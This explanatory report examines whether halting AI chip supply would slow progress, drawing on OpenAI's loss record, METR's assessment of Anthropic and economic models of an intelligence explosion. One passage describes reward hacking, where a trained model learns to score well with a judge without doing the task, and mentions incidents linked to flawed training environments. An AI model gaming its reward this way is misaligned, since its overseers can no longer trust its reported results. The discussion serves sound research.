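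Later that month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture most experts had assumed was true. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis, which computer scientists formulated in 1999, was that any method must take exponential time, meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the company formalized the result in Lean.

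A system that only reproduced expert opinion would have treated the hypothesis as true, because many published results depended on it. This result is strong evidence against an extreme form of premise 1, in which models can do only what people have already written down. It is also evidence against the prediction that performance levels off near human ability, at least in mathematics, which Dearnaley had allowed as an exception.

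People still contributed to these results. They wrote the text that the models first trained on, including the mathematics that the proofs build on, and they formulated the open problems. The model produced no result for roughly nine-tenths of the problems OpenAI gave it. In a more collaborative case, a mathematician at Anthropic says he has solved a famous problem with Claude's help, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

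The results also don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because pretraining was improving quickly too. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster in 2026 than before. More human text and better methods might each have contributed to that improvement.

Using a trained model for mathematics takes little computing. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000. Even at the higher figure, 4,000 attempts would cost $4 million, a small sum for a leading laboratory. Under a hardware halt, laboratories could therefore keep producing results like these on existing chips and use the checked proofs to train later models.

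### Where automatic checks run out

Even in mathematics, a program checks only part of the work. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is trivially false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves an important corollary instead. Experts can usually read the statement easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

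Software tests are weaker checks than proofs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Questions in medicine or economics often have no single short answer that a simple rule can recognize. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* cites 2025 work by Su and colleagues that extended the method to such subjects by having a model compare each answer with an expert's. This makes checking more flexible, but it requires human answers again.

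Developers can also train a second model to judge the quality of work. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well with the judge without doing the task well. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* warns that simple rules do not extend to complex tasks and that both hand-designed and learned rewards can be gamed this way. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for this reason when it trained R1-Zero. Mistakes in the checks can also cause problems outside training. According to a summary of Kaplan's post by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents with its models.

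For many other tasks, a reliable check exists but takes too long. A clinical trial shows whether a drug works, and a year of sales shows whether customers want a product. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. If each real-world trial took a day and a laboratory could run 1,000 at once, 4.9 million trials would take more than 13 years. A learner that needed fewer trials would take less time, and skills from quickly checked tasks might carry over to slower ones. More chips would help only as far as they could simulate the trials accurately, and nobody can yet simulate most patients or customers well enough to replace the real ones. Reed's objection about missing data still applies in these areas.

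## Measurements from inside the leading laboratories

Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they rarely publish how they do it, so most of the experiments described so far used small models. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released some of their own records. These are the most direct evidence on whether progress has begun to stall, but much weaker evidence on how much of the progress came from chips, data or better methods.

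### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. It tested every model on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards, and accepted that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stands.

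*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute the loss. The model reads the start of a text, and the tester looks up the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.91, or about 40 percent.

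The table combines GPT-4.5's loss from Kaplan's comparison with the levels given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

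Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted one straight line to the record until February 2026 and another to the record after that. They left out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and by about 0.156 a year in the second, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

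The improvement shown in the first line was uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, although GPT-5.5 still scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025.

Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, if training compute grows fourfold a year from 10^26 operations, each year's fall in loss is about a fifth smaller than the previous year's. A sevenfold acceleration therefore needs another explanation, such as much faster growth in compute, better methods, better data or a flaw in the measurement.

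### Possible causes of the break

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have distorted the record. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o. If a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token on a 1,000-token file, its total loss is 900. An equally good model whose tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens would have an average loss of 1.00. An uncorrected switch could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter. It would not explain why the loss fell so quickly two years later.

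The choice of test text is a more serious concern. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. He objects that recent models train with more focus on code, so they would improve faster on a test made of code than on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The set may also contain code that OpenAI's own models wrote. If so, it might be unusually easy for newer models to predict, because models assign higher probabilities to their own output, as *ForTIFAI* reports.

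Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against Ord's objection. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with public parameters on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, and the main result hardly depended on which kind Ivanov used. But OpenAI may have shifted toward code more sharply than these models' developers did.

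A greater focus on code would mean that a change in data caused part of the improvement, which would still be real but narrower than a single curve suggests. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from similar decisions about data, such as how much code to include.

The forum writer gw offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026. On this account, it could then apply two years of accumulated research all at once, use chips it had been unable to use for pretraining, and train several progressively larger models within months. gw does not claim that this is certain, but thinks anyone proposing another cause should first rule it out.

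If gw is right, the fast fall is a one-off release of stored-up improvements and will not continue at the same rate. Part of it would also have come from extra training compute, which would support the view that chips matter. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs.

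### Whether text had already run short

GPT-4.5 is a reason to doubt that OpenAI had exhausted the useful text when loss plateaued between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It reached a clearly lower loss in the middle of that plateau, apparently because it was larger, so a bigger network could still learn more from existing text. The plateau may instead reflect a decision to concentrate on reinforcement learning, which was then producing large gains, or the engineering failure that gw describes.

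The fall in 2026 is stronger evidence. The web grows by only about 3 percent a year, so a shortage bad enough to stop progress in 2025 would not have gone away by itself. OpenAI may have found more human data, which would mean premise 2 understates what is left. It may have used synthetic data, contrary to premise 3, or better methods or more compute, contrary to premise 4. The record doesn't show which happened, but none of these explanations is consistent with a stall in progress.

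A milder shortage is still possible. The loss might have fallen even faster with unlimited text, or OpenAI might have spent a great deal to obtain new data. Patel and Han write that laboratories obviously use synthetic data widely, but nobody outside knows how much it contributed here. Code is also where one would expect a shortage to appear last, and Reed's argument about missing records largely does not apply to it. Loss on code could therefore fall rapidly even if there were a serious lack of data on how people run factories or treat patients.

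### Progress that loss does not measure

The break in OpenAI's loss trend does not clearly appear in measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR researchers published in December. They suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index and another measure, MCI, do not. METR published the idea in a research note, which it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

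The loss measures how well a model predicts each token, and a model cannot lower it by reasoning at length before answering. Long reasoning does raise benchmark scores, so capability can rise while the loss stays flat, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. If the METR hypothesis is right, the reverse may have happened in 2026, with token prediction improving more than the capability of models that already reasoned at length. The sevenfold acceleration would then greatly overstate how much faster the models became more useful.

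Ivanov estimated how much progress is possible when the loss does not improve, using 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A simple formula predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date, and explained 90 percent of the variance. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast (interval 35 to 75 percent).

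This suggests that progress would fall to roughly half its usual pace if pretraining stopped improving, whether for lack of text or chips. Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2025 for progress with fixed training compute. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading laboratories, which might find more improvements outside pretraining if they had to. The figure could also be too high, because developers of open models can train on the output of stronger closed models, and they would have less to copy if pretraining had stalled everywhere.

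### Anthropic's modest training runs

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan also reported information about compute that OpenAI's post does not include. Most recent gains in capability came from algorithmic progress, and most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind these models, so studies that rely on such estimates would credit chips with some of what better methods and data achieved.

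Kaplan nevertheless thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent because they concern different uses of chips. Training compute excludes the compute used for failed experiments, small test runs and dataset comparisons, from which the laboratory learned how to train its final model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has 100,000 chips one year and 200,000 the next.

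| Use of chips | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Experiments | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Serving customers | 60,000 | 100,000 |

The second model takes as many operations to train as the first, so by the usual definition the whole improvement is algorithmic progress. But the laboratory used three times as many chips for the experiments that led to that improvement. Someone looking only at a chart of training compute would see a flat line and might conclude that chips had stopped mattering.

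Anthropic's runs are large enough to make this a practical possibility. A recent chip can sustain roughly 10^15 operations a second, so it would need 10^11 seconds to perform 10^26 operations. About 13,000 such chips would finish in three months. Patel and Han write of training across hundreds of thousands of chips, so a model of this size would occupy a small part of a fleet on that scale, and the rest must be used for other work.

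Kaplan also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit on development, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two of them. Laboratories under such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A hardware halt would similarly encourage them to get more out of existing chips.

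### How fast Anthropic's models improve

In November 2026, METR published an outside investigation of Anthropic. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the investigation for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

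Researchers measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They plotted the scores of released and unreleased models against time and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
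| Other reasonable ways to analyze the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From released models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

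One reader, dprkay (2026), redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* to test that idea and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. On dprkay's reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old pace.

These results are strong evidence against a stall, at least on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. Tasks with clear answers are also those for which laboratories can most easily make training data that a computer can check.

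### What caused the acceleration

The METR team is confident that training compute did not start growing faster and so did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at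 METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version.

In the published interviews, some researchers suggested other causes. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, proposes that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes had the same cause, and points out that nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much.

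Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the first half of this account. It reports that the best scores began improving 90 percent faster in April 2024 and connects the change with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The second half is harder to assess. The METR finding about training compute makes it less likely that Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning by using more total compute, but the company could have moved compute there from pretraining. In that case, automatically graded tasks would explain more of the acceleration than automated researchers would. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that doubling the share again may be impossible.

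### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive but argues that the METR team gave AI too much credit. If researchers can prepare many more experiments, a sensible company gives them more chips to run them on. The finding that training compute did not grow faster does not rule this out, because experiments count as research compute.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) splits the credit for the acceleration between AI and research compute. The formula Tadepalli uses weights labor slightly more than compute, so when both increase equally, labor gets 55 percent of the credit and compute gets 45 percent. Applying these shares to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI leaves 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for research compute. The remaining 20 percent is unexplained.

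Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that the company supplied more chips for experiments, but has no measurement of the increase. Staff interviews are consistent with this inference. One researcher said people could now try ten ideas and see what works, and another described being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by writing code. These remarks show that chips are valuable for experiments, but not that Anthropic supplied more of them.

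The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since a laboratory has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers. If the cost of extra compute rises quickly, the laboratory adds less of it, and AI's share of the credit is larger. For that share to reach 80 percent, the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. If labor and compute are hard to substitute for each other, as the interviews suggest, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the cost rises fourfold.

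Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips. To justify a share of 80 percent, it would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that implausible, because how to allocate compute is one of the decisions leading laboratories think about most. The METR figure could also be right if labor mattered far more than compute, with weights of 90 and 10 percent. Tadepalli replies that laboratories spend less on research staff than on research compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, which would be odd if compute mattered so little.

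However, other evidence suggests that AI could have produced the acceleration without an unusual increase in chips. Cotra calculates that, if research compute grew no faster than before, AI would have to speed up researchers roughly tenfold to double the overall pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which would be enough if accurate. But such informal reports may be much too high, and the tenfold figure rests on several guesses.

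METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by "credit". Suppose researchers used to prepare ten experiments a month and had enough chips to run ten. With AI they can prepare 30, so the company gives them enough chips for 30. One could credit AI with the whole increase, because the company would not otherwise have moved the chips. Predicting the effect of a halt, however, requires estimating what would have happened with chips for only ten. AI might help researchers choose the best ten, but the other 20 would have to wait.

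The dispute also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If Tadepalli is right, it is much harder to judge whether the speedup is due to AI.

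### Where the chips go

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how laboratories allocate their compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

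Allocation figures could settle much of the argument with Tadepalli, but only if they include amounts as well as shares. If a company doubles its stock of chips and keeps using a third of them for experiments, its research compute doubles even though the share stays the same. The figures would also need to cover the period before October 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company, and expects them to shift if laboratories agree to slow down.

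Such figures would also have to count the chips that run AI agents doing research. An agent that designs an experiment or writes its code uses computing time before the experiment starts. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that AI use by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026 and reached $7,500 a day, although the real cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of that. Even the part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI therefore depends partly on chips.

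Stable training compute is therefore poor evidence that a hardware halt would do little. The METR team saw no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following 12 months, but Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can add more. Under a halt, it could add chips to research only by taking them from customers or from training, and if most of its final runs are as small as Kaplan indicates, most of those chips would have to come from customers. Experiments would continue at first and might increase for a while. After that, AI systems could keep producing more ideas each month, but the laboratory would have no additional chips to test them on.

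## Economic models of AI research on a fixed stock of chips

Economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs, to estimate how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research. Here the output is the rate at which methods improve, and the inputs are labor and research compute. Their estimates range from a near standstill to an acceleration that would make new chips almost irrelevant. Much of the disagreement comes from two numbers that nobody has measured well: how easily labor can replace compute, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

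### A worked example

Greenblatt uses one of the simplest forms, with the same weights as Tadepalli's split of the credit at Anthropic:

rate of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With these exponents, ten times as much labor speeds up progress by a factor of 3.5, and ten times as much research compute by a factor of 2.8.

Suppose research compute would have tripled every year, but a halt freezes it while labor keeps growing as before. After one year the laboratory has a third of the research compute it would have had, so progress runs at (1/3)^0.45, or 61 percent, of the rate it would have reached. After two years it has a ninth, and progress runs at 37 percent.

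The example assumes that research is equally hard with and without the halt, but a laboratory that makes fewer discoveries has more easy ones left. Suppose labor doubles every year, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort needed for the next equal percentage improvement. Progress then falls to 71 percent of its old rate after one year and 59 percent after two. It levels off at 44 percent, which was labor's share of the growth in research effort before the halt.

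A laboratory could run more experiments by using chips that now train models or serve customers, but this would not offset a halt on new hardware for long. If a third of its chips already run experiments, it could at most triple its research compute, which makes up for one year of lost growth.

AI labor makes the slowdown worse, because it runs on chips too. If AI systems did all the research, and the chips they run on would also have tripled every year without the halt, then after one year both labor and compute would be a third of what they would otherwise have been. Progress would run at 33 percent of the expected rate instead of 61 percent.

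If better methods make AI three times as efficient, the same chips can run three times as many AI researchers and three times as many experiments with models of a given ability. Research effort could therefore keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. Whether it would grow fast enough depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

### How easily labor replaces compute

In Greenblatt's formula, enough labor can always make up for missing compute. A more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution, drops that assumption:

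F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. If it is exactly 1, the formula becomes similar to Greenblatt's.

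The table shows how much research would speed up if labor increased while compute stayed fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally. The limits from 0.5 to 1 follow a calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
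| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

At an elasticity of zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of labor and a fixed amount of compute, so compute caps progress and extra researchers have nothing to do. At the other extreme, a laboratory can replace each missing unit of compute with a fixed amount of labor, for example by designing experiments more carefully or working out the results in advance.

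The elasticity matters less early in a halt than later. If labor and compute would both have tripled every year and a halt freezes only compute, research after one year runs at 33 percent of its no-halt rate with perfect complements and 67 percent with perfect substitutes. After two years the figures are 11 and 56 percent. A government planning a halt of about a year could therefore expect a noticeable slowdown at any elasticity, as long as AI has not yet taken over much of the labor. The case for a long halt depends much more on the elasticity.

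### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly toward compute.

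Each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58 percent more research compute per employee, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, labor would easily replace compute.

But the experiments that matter may be those close in size to a company's largest models. These models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay, even as each operation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version of the model, more labor would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

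Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts include operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent.

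Using the wrong ratio of research compute to training compute would not affect either result if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both. The second result is especially vulnerable because fixing research compute at a third of training compute also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs in that version. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first result is also sensitive to how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

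### When progress speeds up on frozen chips

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether a software intelligence explosion would follow once AI can do all the work of AI research. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas works against the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

Davidson compares the two forces with a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

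An r of 2 means that when research inputs double, efficiency doubles twice. Suppose AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips take 12 months to double efficiency the first time. The same chips can then run twice as many of these systems to work on the next doubling.

- At r = 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work. With twice the workforce it takes 8.5 months, the one after takes 6, and the next takes 4.2.
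- At r = 1, it takes twice as much work, so every doubling takes 12 months.
- At r = 0.5, it takes four times as much work. The next doubling takes 24 months and the one after takes 48.

Any value of r above 1 therefore produces a software intelligence explosion, which lasts until the methods approach some limit or r falls. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

Eth and Davidson found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which puts r above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. It calls the evidence on compute mixed and concludes that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold but were probably approaching it.

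These estimates may be too high for a halt, because companies' research compute was growing along with their staff. If compute grew at least as fast as staff, and Greenblatt's weights are right, labor alone can account for at most 55 percent of the effect. That would reduce the range from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.7–1.0, nearly all of it below the threshold. Davidson replies that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so both inputs would grow during an explosion. If small experiments are good enough, the reduction in the range would be too large.

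Whitfill and Wu derive the same dependence mathematically. When labor and compute are substitutes, an explosion requires r above 1. When they are complements, an explosion is much less likely, because each discovery would have to make further discoveries so much easier that even a constant staff of human researchers would produce an explosion.

More AI researchers may also waste effort by duplicating work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams could make the same discovery, and the second copy would be worth almost nothing. If the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.7, ten times as many researchers make progress only about five times as fast. Past estimates of r include some of this loss, but laboratories have never had to coordinate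 millions of researchers.

Until AI can do every task, reliance on people may also slow AI-driven research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of better technology. Each unit of compute can supply more AI research, and a smaller share of tasks requires people. Because the tasks are complements, a large gain in research per unit of compute can be worth little if people must still do the same share of tasks. The model leaves out limits on training and experiments, so a lack of chips could still prevent an intelligence explosion that the model allows.

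### Whether the loop is already strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the strength of the loop from existing data. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where gaining one point takes about a 15 percent rise in efficiency. It puts r at about 1 because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. A one-point gain must therefore make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to sustain itself without more chips or people. Otherwise, each new model adds too little to research for the next improvement to be as large.

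Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. A twofold gain, the top of the range that technical workers gave in a METR survey, would mean about 4 percent per point. Both rates are below 15 percent, although the benefit per point seems to be rising.

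The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Ho guesses, while research inputs still tripled, r would be 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough for an explosion. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether the laboratories are above the threshold, and it can't rule out an explosion on present chips.

Another result in the paper is clearer evidence against a near-term explosion. METR compared how much people and AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model for the same money. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on human work kept producing gains.

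Even if an acceleration starts, it may stop early. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI agents make one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total compute needed falls only by about half, because the other process has not improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls accelerations that stop early "growth spurts". It also considers an acceleration limited to easily checked tasks, such as optimizing software, more likely in the near term than one that extends to most useful work.

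### Davidson's odds and the case against them

In Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite limited compute at 10 to 40 percent. He defined such an explosion as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) in under a year without more hardware. That increase would take five years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and more than ten if it improved threefold a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a less demanding threshold, and gives a probability of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

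Davidson was replying to an argument from Epoch AI that draws on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited AI labor could speed it up only about sixfold, and it would then slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Economists' estimates for other industries imply limits between twofold and a hundredfold.

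He gives several reasons to expect more from AI research. The economic studies mostly compare labor-to-capital ratios that differ by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise the ratio by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the benefit of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best. Unlike a factory, an AI laboratory can also run its experiments in miniature by testing ideas on small models, stop bad runs early and improve every part of its software.

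He finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and considers elasticities between 0.83 and 1 most likely. In this range, compute would hardly hold back an intelligence explosion until labor had grown about 100,000-fold.

Even if most of these points are right, the conclusion is open to doubt, because the best methods may prove their value only in large runs, which a halt would limit. Davidson's observation that such runs became rarer over ten years without slowing algorithmic progress is good evidence against a strict cap. But total compute grew enormously over the same decade, so the observation is weaker evidence that research could keep its pace with no growth in compute. His belief that a tenfold limit is too low also rests on judgment and conversations with researchers, since nobody has tried adding that much labor. His range seems about as wide as the evidence warrants.

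### The reply on scale-dependent improvements

Historical estimates of r may be too high because much past progress came from methods that help more in larger training runs. These estimates include the extra benefit the methods gained as runs grew, which would not occur on a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson accepted in November 2026 that this counts against an explosion, but argued that the effect is small if companies measure progress over short periods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the benefit of scale, the company should train a model with the new methods using only 10^25 operations, then estimate how much compute the old methods would need to match it. If they would need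 2.5 × 10^25, the gain relevant to a halt is 2.5-fold.

Measured in growth rates, this correction lowers r by about a quarter. The published range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.9 to 1.4, which still mostly favors acceleration. The correction can be far larger over longer periods, as his invented figures for mixture of experts illustrate.

The weak point in Davidson's argument is his guess about how companies measure progress. The public estimates of r come from historical data, some covering many years, and would need their own correction. Davidson asks AI companies to publish measurements of new methods at the previous year's scale, which would show directly how much of the yearly gain remains without more compute.

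The record of past methods could also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating how effective a long halt would be. Researchers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a lasting limit they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

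### Estimates of the delay

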